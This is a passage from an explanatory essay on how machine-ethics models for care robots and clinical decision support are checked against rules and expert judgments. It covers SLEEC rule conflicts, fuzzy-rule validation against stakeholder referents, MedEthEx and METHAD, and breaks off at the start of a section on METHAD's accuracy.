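Developers would also have to add safety to the intended consequences of an evacuation in the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print. The model lists people leaving the house as the intended consequence, but only their being safe has a positive utility. If the model is read literally, the plan has no intended good consequence and so fails the third condition as well. This omission is as easy to overlook as the one Dennis and Fisher discuss.

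### An invented case from palliative care

The same coding choice could decide whether a dying patient gets pain relief. In this invented example, a patient is in severe pain, and a drug would relieve it but make her unconscious. The developers give relief a utility of +10 and sedation a utility of −4, and they list only relief as intended. Three ways of coding the case give different results:

| Coding | Causal chain | Total utility | Verdict |
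|---|---|---|---|
| Sedation as a side effect | The drug causes relief and, separately, sedation (−4) | +6 | Permitted |
| Sedation as the means | The drug causes sedation (−4), which causes relief | +6 | Forbidden |
| Sedation as a neutral means | The drug causes sedation (0), which causes relief and also the loss of her last conversations (−4) | +6 | Permitted |

If the drug dulls the pain directly, the patient would have relief even without the sedation, so the program permits the drug. If she stops feeling pain only because she is unconscious, sedation is the means of relief, and the program forbids it. A defender of the doctrine could reasonably say the program is working as intended, because the doctrine is meant to distinguish side effects from means. The developers then need a pharmacologist to tell them which causal chain is correct for this drug.

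The third coding is more troubling because it applies the smart-home repair to the case the doctrine had forbidden, and the verdict changes even though the drug and the patient are the same. Developers can nearly always describe a bad means as neutral and treat its harm as a later consequence. Unless someone decides beforehand what is bad in itself, the fourth condition forbids very little. A model checker could confirm that each version follows its own causal model, but it couldn't determine which version is right.

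### Conflicts in rules for care robots

A real care robot needs more than one requirement. Researchers often write these requirements as SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule has a trigger and a response, often with a time limit and exceptions that begin with "unless". Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate the method with ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules concern emergencies:

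- **Fire:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **Fall:** when the person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

Suppose that she falls and declines help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The fire rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. No robot could obey both. A model checker that compares rules in pairs detected this conflict, and Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the ban on calling to one minute. (Their discussion gives the original ban as three minutes, which would also conflict with the fire rule if the alarm sounded soon enough after the fall.)

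The repair removes the contradiction but reduces the protection for someone who refuses help when there is no fire. An exception for fire would have kept the longer ban. Both solutions are logically consistent, so the people writing the rules have to decide how much weight to give the refusal.

A separate tool that analyses the whole rule set together showed that the fall rule was too restrictive. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbade the robot to call for help when she needed it most. The revised rule bans the call only if she is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new way to check whether she is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether she answers.

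Calinescu and colleagues also show how to check a robot's design against its rules. In their example, the engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. In the counterexample, the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal. Three minutes pass before it abandons the task, and two more before she assents and it calls for help. The five-minute total exceeds the four-minute limit, and the engineers can trace the sequence directly to the cause.

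### Larger rule sets

In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) examined rule sets for nine systems, four of them in health or care. Their method checks whether any sequence of events can meet a given set of logical conditions. To find a conflict, the tool looks for a situation that triggers a rule when other rules already block the response it requires. To find a gap, the stakeholders describe some bad behaviour, and the tool looks for a sequence of events that includes it without breaking any rule. The stakeholders then decide whether the gap is real.

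| System | Purpose | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies | Real gaps | Rejected gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | Help for elderly and disabled people | 39 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BSN | Monitoring patients for emergencies | 29 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DressAssist | Help with dressing and basic care | 31 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| DAISY | Triage in an emergency department | 26 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The four sets contain 125 rules and 16 confirmed faults. The people who wrote the rules, including an ethicist, a lawyer and engineers, had missed these faults when they reviewed the rules by hand. The tool took less than a minute for each system. The conflicts across the nine systems each arose only in a narrow set of circumstances, which helps explain why readers overlook them.

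Ten of the 16 faults were gaps, and the tool could find a gap only after someone had thought of the bad behaviour. The tool can establish that the rules let patients disconnect their health sensors, but stakeholders had to settle questions such as whether the rules should allow this, which is a dispute between autonomy and beneficence.

The method detects only some kinds of conflict, so finding none in BSN is weaker evidence than it appears. The stakeholders were also co-authors of the paper, although they worked separately from the tool's developers. There was no controlled comparison with other methods. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents the tool as a complete editing environment in which people from different professions can write and debug rules.

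None of the four systems is clearly in clinical use. Feng and colleagues list BSN, DressAssist and DAISY as prototypes and ALMI as deployed, but two years later Calinescu and colleagues describe ALMI as a prototype. In any case, the 2024 analysis covered the written rules, not the behaviour of working systems.

### What "unless" means at the bedside

Before a tool can check a rule, someone has to translate it into logic, and "unless" is hard to translate consistently. One SLEEC rule requires a care robot to open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but a second "unless" restores the requirement if the user is highly distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) reports that earlier translations treated "unless" as "or", which leads to inconsistencies when a rule has more than one exception. The curtain rule could then mean that at least one of "open", "undressed" and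 "distressed" is true, or that "open or undressed" and "open or distressed" are both true. If the user is undressed but calm and the curtains stay closed, the robot obeys the rule under the first reading and breaks it under the second.

A newer translation avoids this inconsistency but can still surprise a clinician. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine SLEEC rules for a robot that supports patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. They ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the robot responded as expected every time. Together, the nine rules have more than twenty yes-or-no conditions, which gives over a million combinations. Each rule has only a few conditions, so the tests probably covered the individual rules well, but they could easily have missed a rare interaction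 between rules.

The expected answers came from the same rules and the same reading of "unless". The tests therefore show that the program follows its rules, and they could not reveal a mistake in the rules themselves. The mealtime rule may contain one. If the patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds her, with three exceptions:

- unless she is asleep, in which case it gently wakes her within five minutes or else alerts a nurse;
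- unless she is in REM sleep, in which case it lets her sleep and informs a nurse;
- unless she is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case it alerts a nurse.

In De Sanctis and colleagues' code, an exception applies only if all the earlier ones apply too. The rule is small enough to check exhaustively by hand against the requirement "if she is at risk of hypoglycaemia, alert a nurse at once". There are three realistic cases. If she is in REM sleep, the robot alerts a nurse. If she is asleep but not in REM sleep, it tries to wake her and alerts a nurse only if that fails. If she is awake, it only reminds her to eat. The requirement fails in the last two cases, and all 750 tests could pass without anyone noticing.

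A reminder may be enough for an awake patient at slight risk. De Sanctis and colleagues also say, about an exercise rule with the same structure as the mealtime rule, that the robot's basic control program should handle severe physical problems. But a nurse who read the mealtime rule in English would probably expect an alert in all three cases. The rule would produce those alerts in the SLEEC language that Calinescu and colleagues use, because the last exception that holds takes priority even if earlier exceptions do not hold.

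Four academics in computing-related fields, all of whom had published on SLEEC methods, reviewed the nine rules. They suggested corrections to each rule's wording, exceptions and associated principles, but no clinicians or patients took part in the review. The tests supplied simulated conditions to a small wheeled robot. De Sanctis and colleagues build on the logical translation developed in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which states that an ethical review of the entire system remains essential.

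## Comparing a model with rules written by clinicians, patients and ethics boards

Experts in the field can review a model's rules, and Dyoub and Lisi propose that they also write their own rules for the medication decision. The experts' rules then serve as the referent, the standard against which the robot's model is compared.

The experts write the referent in the same language as the model so the two can be compared line by line. The referent's rules can lead from facts to a level of risk, from risk to an action, or straight from facts to an action. The experts also supply a few expected values for how true a certain conclusion should be for a certain input.

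*Static validation* compares the two rule sets without running the model. The validator lists the facts, risk levels, actions and rules in the model's Petri net and looks for anything that appears only in the referent. *Dynamic validation* runs the model on the experts' inputs and checks whether the truth degrees reach the expected values.

### One referent and two tests

The referent of July 2025 has the same risk table as the model but adds one fact, the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine, which can be low, medium or high. When the risk is low, the robot should accept a refusal only if the long-term consequences are low too, and otherwise try again later. A patient who could miss tablets for a month without harm, but might lose her sight in ten years without them, would get a second visit.

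Static validation found that the model lacked long-term consequences and the referent's rule for trying again later. On a strict comparison, it also lacked the referent's rule for accepting a refusal, because it accepted every low-risk refusal. Dyoub and Lisi added the missing parts. The six certainty factors they print for the revised model are the same as the referent's, in the same order, and splitting the referent's six rules produces the revised model's 14 transitions. The revised model therefore appears to be a copy of the referent.

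They then ran two dynamic tests:

- **High risk:** high severity is true to degree 0.9 and a bad mental condition to degree 0.8. The experts expected high risk to exceed 0.70. The model gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which passes.
- **Try again later:** medium severity is true to degree 0.9, and a good mental condition and medium long-term consequences to degree 0.8 each. The experts expected "try again later" to exceed 0.70. The published result is 0.64, which fails.

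The published 0.64 is actually the degree of low risk, 0.8 × 0.8. The calculation leaves out the action rule's factor, which is also 0.8. Including it gives 0.512.

No other patient could have reached the threshold the experts had set either. Even if every condition were fully true, the two chained factors would limit "try again later" to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the route through medium risk would limit it to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

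Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the model contains semantic errors. But "try again later" is the only action that these inputs support, and the referent prescribes it, so the robot would have made the choice the experts wanted. If the revised model is a copy of the referent, the test failed because the experts' rules don't match their expected values. A validator should look for such mismatches before using a referent to judge anything else.

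### Three referents

In February 2026, Dyoub and Lisi replaced the single referent with three, labelled as the views of a patient advocate, a clinician or frontline nurse, and a hospital ethics board. Each has its own rules, order of principles, risk bands and tolerance for disagreement. The clinician ranks non-maleficence first, beneficence second and autonomy third, while the ethics board swaps the first two. The patient advocate's bands leave the most room for refusal, and according to a note beside them, delay is preferable to immediately overriding the patient.

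| Referent | Accept | Try again later | Try again now | Tolerance | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | below 50% risk | 50% to 80% | above 80% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Clinician | below 50% | 50% to just under 60% | 60% and above | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Ethics board | below 50% | 50% to 70% | above 70% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Two scores measure agreement with a referent. The action score, *S*<sub>A</sub>, compares the model's output with the actions the referent accepts at that level of risk. For a band with a single action *a*, as here, it is simply the model's truth degree for *a*:

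*S*<sub>A</sub> = α(*a*)

The principle score compares the referent's order of principles with the scores the model gives them:

*S*<sub>P</sub> = (1/|*O*|) × Σ sat(*p*, *q*)

*O* is the set of pairs in which the referent ranks principle *p* above principle *q*, and "sat" measures whether the model's scores follow that order. The result is the share of pairs the model orders correctly. Three ranked principles make three pairs, so if each pair counts as either right or wrong, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and only 1 meets any of the three thresholds. The different tolerances would then affect only the action score.

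An output agrees with a referent if both scores are at least 1 minus the tolerance. The model counts as valid if, for every possible input, its output agrees with at least one referent.

Dyoub and Lisi apply the action score to the run in which the model estimated the risk at 63.1% and gave degrees of 0.81 for "try again now" and 0.49 for "try again later". The clinician's band for this risk contains "try again now", so the clinician's score is 0.81, below the threshold of 0.85. The advocate's and the board's bands contain "try again later", so their scores are both 0.49, below the advocate's threshold of 0.75 and the board's of 0.80, and the model failed all three comparisons.

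The robot prefers the action that the clinician's band requires, and fails that comparison only because the action's truth degree is slightly low. It fails the other two because the advocate and the board would have it do something else.

The comparison also applies the bands to the model's own risk estimate without checking that estimate. If a doctor would put this patient's risk at 40%, all three sets of rules would call for the robot to accept her refusal, but the action scores would not show that the model's estimate was wrong.

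### How far the referents differ

The three sets of bands differ only between 60% and 80% risk, and only on whether to try again now or later. None of them allows a refusal to be accepted at a risk of 50% or more.

This range of views is narrow. When the man refuses an antibiotic because of his religious beliefs, for example, no referent represents the view that the robot should accept his refusal. Under the patient advocate's rules, the consequences for him are serious enough for the robot to try again now, and the board's rules give the same result. The clinician's rules have no entry for his combination of high severity and a good mental condition.

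All three referents, like the one from 2025, use severity, mental condition and long-term consequences, but none includes whether the patient has understood what she is refusing. Static validation can't reveal that a model omits a fact if every referent omits it too.

### What the clinician's rules caught

The original model accepted a severely depressed patient's refusal of treatment for a mild illness. Verification did not flag this as an error, because the combination of low severity and a bad mental condition led to exactly one answer. The 2025 referent also rated this combination as low risk, so validation did not flag it either.

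The clinician's referent of 2026 rates this combination as medium risk. Dyoub and Lisi changed the model to match, and the robot now tries again later. Neither the advocate's nor the board's referent has a rule for this combination, so the static comparison would have missed the problem without the clinician's rules. The five-level table that Dyoub and Lisi published in 2024 rated low severity with a *very* bad mental condition as medium risk, but this rating was lost in the three-level version.

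This correction is the best evidence in the case study for using several referents. Dyoub and Lisi also argue more generally that, with a single referent, a validator may mistake a principled disagreement for a malfunction. Separate scores show where stakeholders agree and disagree. For instance, before a hospital buys the robot, the scores should be used to show it that its clinicians and ethics board want different things from the robot at 63.1% risk.

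Using several referents can also make a complete model impossible. For medium severity with a bad mental condition, the clinician's rules give medium risk and the advocate's give high risk, so a model with both rules would contradict itself. Dyoub and Lisi keep the high-risk rating and do not list the clinician's rule among those missing. That may be the right choice, but they settle a disagreement between stakeholders without recording it.

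### Conflicts in the repaired rules

Static validation in 2026 again found that long-term consequences were missing. It also listed the clinician's risk rule and eight action rules as missing. Four new rules were enough to cover the eight action rules, because several of them differ only in their certainty factors.

All four match the ethics board's rules exactly, including the certainty factors. For accepting a refusal when both the risk and the long-term consequences are low, the advocate's factor is 0.95, the clinician's is 0.70 and the board's is 0.88, which the revised model uses. Dyoub and Lisi do not explain why the board's confidence should prevail.

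They also kept the three original action rules, and this creates conflicts. Suppose a patient has mild high blood pressure and a clear mind. Her risk today is low, but leaving the condition untreated would have serious long-term consequences. The original rule says to accept her refusal because the risk is low. One of the new rules says to try again now if the risk is high *or* the long-term consequences are serious. Both rules fire:

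- "Accept" gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The action rule has the tag autonomy.
- "Try again now" gets 1 × 0.94 = 0.94. The tags are non-maleficence and beneficence.

The conflict check on principles is meant to find this pairing of autonomy and non-maleficence. The overlap between fuzzy sets has no effect here because each of the patient's inputs fits fully into one level. If the robot picks the action with the highest degree, it will press her immediately.

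The full set of outcomes is:

| | Low long-term consequences | Medium long-term consequences | High long-term consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | accept | accept *and* try again later | accept *and* try again now |
| **Medium risk** | try again later | try again later | try again later *and* try again now |
| **High risk** | try again now | try again now | try again now |

Each level of risk now covers three of the nine combinations of severity and mental condition. The three cells with two answers therefore cover nine of the 27 combinations of all three inputs. In the original model, no combination led to more than one answer.

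The board's rule for low risk with medium long-term consequences adds support for "try again later" but can never outweigh the original rule, which supports "accept". The original rule gives "accept" the degree of low risk multiplied by 0.8, while the board's rule gives "try again later" at most that degree multiplied by 0.72. The validator can confirm that the board's rule is present, although on its own the rule never changes what the robot does.

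The 2025 repair avoided these conflicts by replacing the original rule for accepting with the referent's conditional one. It also changed the answer for the patient with high blood pressure to "try again later". Seven months later, the strongest recommendation for the same patient was "try again now".

The revised model also has a new duplicate, because two rules now lead from high risk to "try again now" with the same tags, one with a factor of 0.90 and the other with 0.94. Dyoub and Lisi report structural checks only for the original twelve normalised rules, not for the revised seventeen, so the earlier clean result doesn't apply to the model they went on to validate. Any change made during validation has to be verified again, which would take little time for a model this small.

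### Raising certainty factors to pass

To improve the scores at 63.1% risk, Dyoub and Lisi suggest raising two certainty factors. The factor for trying again now at high risk would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, and the factor for trying again later at medium risk from 0.70 to 0.90. They mention adding a new rule with a factor of 0.90 as an alternative to the second change.

The published degrees of 0.81 and 0.49 correspond to 0.9 for high risk and 0.7 for medium risk, each multiplied by the original action rule's factor. With the new factors, "try again now" rises to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and "try again later" to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The first figure clears the clinician's threshold by 0.005. The second remains well below the thresholds of the advocate and the board. (The added rule with a factor of 0.94 should already have raised "try again now" to 0.846, so the published run apparently didn't use it.)

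Even the clinician's agreement is doubtful, because the principle score must also pass. The clinician ranks non-maleficence above beneficence, but every rule in the model tagged non-maleficence is also tagged beneficence, so non-maleficence can at most tie with beneficence. Unless the formula gives credit for ties or near misses, the model can't satisfy the clinician's referent for any patient, and changing the certainty factors wouldn't help.

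Each referent also has two expected values, like those of 2025. Dyoub and Lisi work through the advocate's two values and say the same procedure applies to the others. The table below applies their stated formula to all six values, first with the revised rules and then with all the increases they propose, including one described below the table.

| Referent | Input, with truth degrees | Expected value | Revised rules | With raised factors |
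|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | medium severity 0.95, bad mental condition 0.9 | high risk above 0.80 | 0.81, pass | 0.81, pass |
| Advocate | low severity 0.9, good mental condition 0.8, low long-term consequences 0.85 | accept above 0.70 | 0.563, fail | 0.634, fail |
| Clinician | high severity 0.85, average mental condition 0.8 | high risk above 0.70 | 0.72, pass | 0.72, pass |
| Clinician | medium risk 0.8, medium long-term consequences 0.85 | try again later above 0.70 | 0.624, fail | 0.72, pass |
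| Board | high risk 0.85 | try again now above 0.75 | 0.799, pass | 0.808, pass |
| Board | high long-term consequences 0.8 | try again now above 0.75 | 0.752, pass | 0.752, pass |

Dyoub and Lisi report 0.64 for the advocate's failed test. They propose raising the factor of the low-risk rule from 0.8 to 0.9, which they say brings "accept" to 0.72 and passes the test. As in 2025, the calculation leaves out the action rule's factor. The strongest applicable action rule has a factor of 0.88, and 0.72 × 0.88 = 0.634, which still fails. If the action rule stayed at 0.88, the low-risk rule would need a factor above 0.994, which would require the experts to be almost certain of it.

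A larger difficulty is that the definition of validity requires agreement for *every* input. In the easiest case, the patient has a mild illness, a clear mind and no serious long-term consequences, and all three referents would have the robot accept her refusal. But under the stated formula, the revised rules give "accept" a degree of at most 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.704, which is too low even for the advocate. Raising the low-risk factor from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the maximum to 0.792, which is enough for the advocate alone.

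Under all three referents, the robot should try again later when the risk is between 50% and 60%. Even with every proposed increase, trying again can reach at most 0.648, so the robot fails validation against all three even if it chooses that action.

The problem arises because each extra rule in a chain multiplies the truth degree by another number below 1, and the thresholds are not adjusted for this. A validator could avoid it by checking whether the model's highest-ranked action is the one the referent accepts. At 63.1% risk, the model would then agree with the clinician and disagree with the patient and the ethics board.

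If experts reconsider a rule and trust it more, the developer should raise its factor. But if the developer raises it because a score is too low, passing the same test afterwards is no longer independent evidence. The only fair check would be to test the model on new cases that were not used in the adjustment.

*ff4ERA* (2025), a related framework from the University of Bari, scores several ethical risks at once, using certainty factors assigned with the help of domain experts. Its developers ran a Sobol analysis, which divides the variation in a model's output among its inputs, and found that the experts' weights and certainty factors had the dominant influence. They treat this as support for the design, but it also means that whoever adjusts the factors has a great deal of control over the result. The finding may not fully apply to the medication model, which combines its numbers differently.

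Raising the factors in the medication model can also change the robot's choice for other patients. Suppose the earlier patient, with fully medium severity and a mental condition that is average to degree 0.6 and bad to degree 0.4, has low long-term consequences. Under the original factors, "try again now" beat "try again later" by 0.324 to 0.294. Under the raised factors, "try again later" wins by 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378 to 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.342, so the robot now leaves her alone for a while. This may well be better for her, but nobody had her case in mind when they raised the factors, and nobody checked the new answer.

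Dyoub and Lisi propose, as future work, a systematic study of how changes in certainty factors, fuzzy sets and inputs affect the outcome.

### How many referents should agree

If one agreeing referent is enough, adding a referent can only make it easier for the model to pass. The new referent may approve outputs that the others rejected, but it can't withdraw their approvals. A developer whose model fails against three referents could therefore look for a fourth that approves its outputs.

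The rule also allows a different referent to agree each time. Suppose a robot tries again now with a patient at 65% risk, but waits to try again with a patient at 75%. The clinician's band covers the first choice and the advocate's covers the second, so the rule permits both. Yet the robot is pressing the patient in less danger and waiting with the one in more danger, which no stakeholder would endorse as a policy.

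Dyoub and Lisi consider an output acceptable if it meets the ethical expectations of at least one legitimate stakeholder. A serious argument for this leniency is that, where reasonable people disagree, requiring unanimity would rule out every possible answer, including the one a good nurse would give. But the argument depends on the stakeholder being legitimate, and the validity rule includes no test for who qualifies.

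Stricter rules lead to different answers. The table applies four rules to the published bands, considering only the actions:

| Risk | One referent is enough | All three must agree | Majority | One is enough, but the advocate has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 50% to 60% | later | later | later | later |
| 60% to 70% | later or now | no valid answer | later | later |
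| 70% to 80% | later or now | no valid answer | now | later |
| Above 80% | now | now | now | now |

Requiring unanimity leaves the robot without a valid answer between 60% and 80%. That could be useful if the robot then called a nurse, since the stakeholders disagree about these patients, but if nobody can come, the robot still has no valid answer.

The majority rule reproduces the ethics board's bands exactly, because the board's thresholds lie between those of the other two. Adding a second clinician with the same bands as the first would create ties in the 60% to 70% range, and adding a third would give the clinicians a majority. Whoever chooses the panel therefore has much of the influence over the result.

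A veto for the patient advocate similarly reproduces the advocate's bands, because each band has only one acceptable action. A real advocate might prefer to wait at 75% risk but not object to accepting the refusal. To give the advocate a veto without letting them make the whole decision, the validator would need to ask them which actions are intolerable as well as which one is best. The published referents don't contain this information.

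A hospital can keep the separate scores instead of reducing the comparison to a pass or a fail. The scores are more informative than any of the four rules, provided someone with authority over the robot reads them and decides how to handle the disagreements.

### Who wrote the referents

The value of all these comparisons depends on whose views the referents contain, and little is known about that. In 2024, Dyoub and Lisi left consulting domain experts to future work. In July 2025, they attributed the expected values to a domain expert and said they had discussed the completed rules with domain experts. They named lay people, domain experts and legal standards as possible sources for a referent, noted that each has limitations, and left the construction of referents to future work.

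The account from February 2026 also mentions discussions with domain experts. It doesn't state how many experts took part, what their professions were, how they were chosen or how they settled disagreements. As a next step, Dyoub and Lisi propose workshops in which patients, clinicians, ethicists, engineers and regulators would design and contest the referents. They acknowledge that writing the rules involves subjective judgement, which limits reproducibility, and that the system's quality depends on how adequate and diverse the expert input is.

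The "patient advocate" is therefore best read as an illustration of what an advocate might say. The rules also suggest that nobody asked the three stakeholders the same questions. Of the nine combinations of severity and mental condition, the advocate's risk rules cover seven, the clinician's six and the board's three. The advocate's rules omit the most dangerous combination, high severity with a bad mental condition. Only low severity with a good mental condition and medium severity with an average one appear in all three referents.

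## Comparing a model with ethicists' judgments on cases

Ethicists who would struggle to write a full set of rules can often still say what should happen to a particular patient, so their verdicts on cases can also serve as a referent. Developers of learning programs need such verdicts both to train the program and to test it, and the test is informative only if its cases are kept separate from the training cases. MedEthEx and METHAD, the two models trained on such verdicts, have both been tested only on a small scale.

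### A rule learned from four cases

MedEthEx covers only the refusal dilemma, with a human professional who can accept the refusal or try again. Anderson and colleagues score both actions on three duties:

- **Non-maleficence** runs from −2 (the action will probably lead to severe harm that was preventable) to +2 (it will probably prevent severe harm).
- **Beneficence** runs from −2 (the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life a great deal) to +2 (this action probably will).
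- **Respect for autonomy** is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is.

The harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe. The benefit also has three levels, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

The program works with differences between the two actions. For the man who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, accepting scores −2, −2 and +2, and trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. Accepting is therefore 4 points behind on non-maleficence, 4 behind on beneficence and 3 ahead on autonomy. His was one of four training cases. The numbers below show how far the preferred action is ahead or behind on each duty:

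| Refusal | Verdict | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because the patient has convinced himself he has no cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
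| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Anderson and her co-authors also gave the program four negative examples, made by swapping the two actions in each case. They then used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical conditions that fit all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The result was four sets of minimum differences, and an action is preferable if it meets every minimum in at least one set:

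| Set | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | any | at least 3 |
| B | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| C | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| D | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

In words, the professional should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large benefit. She should accept every fully autonomous refusal. Of the 18 cases, she should accept the refusal in 11 and challenge it in 7.

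Anderson and colleagues chose logical conditions because they considered simple weights too limited to express how the duties relate. Two of their training cases prove this. If non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy had fixed positive weights *n*, *b* and *a*, accepting the refusal of the antibiotic would require 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. Trying again with the cancer patient would require 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, which is the same as 4*n* + 4*b* > 4*a*. Together these give 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible, so no set of weights can reproduce the veto that a fully autonomous refusal has on this scale.

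### How much the four cases prove

Anderson and her co-authors took the correct answers from their project's own ethicist, whose views they say reflect a general consensus, and from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. A rule learned from four cases covered the other 14, which they count in favour of their approach.

Twelve of those 14 cases were easy, though, because the program's examples already implied the answers. If a professional should accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient will probably die, she should also accept one when less is at stake, so the antibiotic case settles the eight other fully autonomous refusals. The same reasoning from the virus case settles one more, and from the cancer case another three. The program had to go beyond its examples in only two cases, where the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm without improving the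 patient's quality of life. Its answer in both, to try again, is sensible, but two cases are very little evidence that a method generalises.

Much of the ethical judgment is also made when the user scores the case, before the program runs. The doctor in the facial surgery case is convinced that depression explains the refusal. If the patient has instead made peace with his appearance, his refusal may be fully autonomous, and the program's advice would then be to accept it rather than try again to change his mind. MedEthEx includes questions to help the user assign scores, but comparing the rule with an ethicist's judgments on cases that are already scored can't show whether two doctors would score the same patient alike.

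### The ethical Turing test

Susan and Michael Anderson later proposed a more demanding comparison, the *ethical Turing test*. It adapts Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. The program and a group of ethicists answer the same dilemmas, and the program passes if enough of its answers match the ethicists'.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object to moral versions of Turing's test because these tests reward imitation. A machine may have bad reasons for giving the same answers as a good judge, and matching answers do not make anyone accountable for what the machine does. Arnold and Scheutz would rather have developers verify a reasoning process that is open to inspection.

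High agreement with an ethicist can be misleading, as MedEthEx's own dilemma shows. A program that accepted every refusal would agree with the ethicist in 11 of the 18 cases (61%). A program that accepted only fully autonomous refusals and challenged all others would agree in 16 (89%), even though it ignored harm and benefit. For example, it would press the patient with the virus to take a drug that would make little difference.

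A defender of the test can reply that nobody has to rely on matches alone. MedEthEx's rule fits into one sentence, so an ethicist can first judge whether its reasons are good and then use the matches to check whether its consequences are acceptable. This answers the worry about bad reasons well, at least for programs with readable rules. It does less for accountability, because a clinician or a hospital still has to answer to the patient for a bad decision, even when the rule is readable.

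### How METHAD reaches a recommendation

METHAD covers a much wider range of dilemmas, including abortion, consent in minors, advance directives and futile treatment. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. The user enters up to twenty facts about a case, and the program returns a number between 0 (strongly against the intervention) and 1 (strongly in favour).

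The program's questions are organized by principle. For beneficence, the user estimates how much the treatment could improve the patient's life expectancy and quality of life, and how likely each gain is. The user also sets a slider to show whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better one. For non-maleficence, the user estimates possible losses and their likelihood, and enters how willing the patient is to take the risk. For autonomy, the user enters whether the patient is an adult and which of four levels describes her capacity to decide. If her capacity is impaired, the user also enters how well any advance directive fits the situation and how well a surrogate knows her wishes.

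Meier and colleagues left justice out of METHAD because theories of fair distribution conflict, health systems follow different ones, and the team did not want to build one country's politics into a pilot study. METHAD therefore gives the same advice whether a treatment is cheap or takes the last bed in intensive care, and the user has to consider cost and scarcity separately.

METHAD is a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network whose nodes stand for concepts and whose connections stand for causal influence. It has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes represent facts, such as whether the patient is an adult, and others represent principles or the final recommendation. Each connection has a weight, positive if the first concept strengthens the second and negative if it weakens it. The ethicists on the team advised on which concepts to include and which to connect.

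At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. An S-shaped function then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Meier and colleagues give this rule in words. As a formula, it is:

*A*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = *f*(Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ji</sub> × *A*<sub>j</sub>(*t*))

*A*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the value of node *i* at step *t*, *w*<sub>ji</sub> is the weight of the connection from node *j* to node *i*, and *f* is the S-shaped function, commonly *f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). Suppose, with invented weights, that the connection to autonomy from full capacity has a weight of 0.8 and the one from adulthood has a weight of 0.4. For an adult with full capacity, the weighted inputs total 1.2, so the autonomy node takes the value 0.77. This value is then used to update the nodes that autonomy influences, and the process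 repeats until the values settle.

A *genetic algorithm* finds the weights. It starts with a pool of random sets of weights and keeps those that produce recommendations closest to the ethicists' verdicts. It combines these into a new generation, occasionally making random changes, and repeats the process until the results are good enough or stop improving.

### Where the verdicts came from

The team needed a *label* for each case, a number for how strongly the correct answer favours the intervention. It took cases from seven collections published between 1989 and 2017. It chose these over court rulings, because law and ethics can diverge, and over surveys of the public, because a survey can't convey the detail of a clinical case.

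The case collections often suggested a solution. Where they did not, the team's own ethicists labeled the case with the decision they expected a clinical ethics committee to reach. No committee checked these labels. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that even real committee decisions would not be morally objective, and they aimed only for METHAD to reproduce the advice that such committees typically give.

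Labels written by the developers are a problem for validation because the same group also selected the concepts, connected them and translated each story into numbers. If the team had a particular view of refusals, it could shape both the model and the standard for judging it. The technical companion paper, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022), therefore claims only that the model approximates the answers of the team's own ethicists fairly well. Ethicists from another hospital might have given different labels.

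### Reading the 75%

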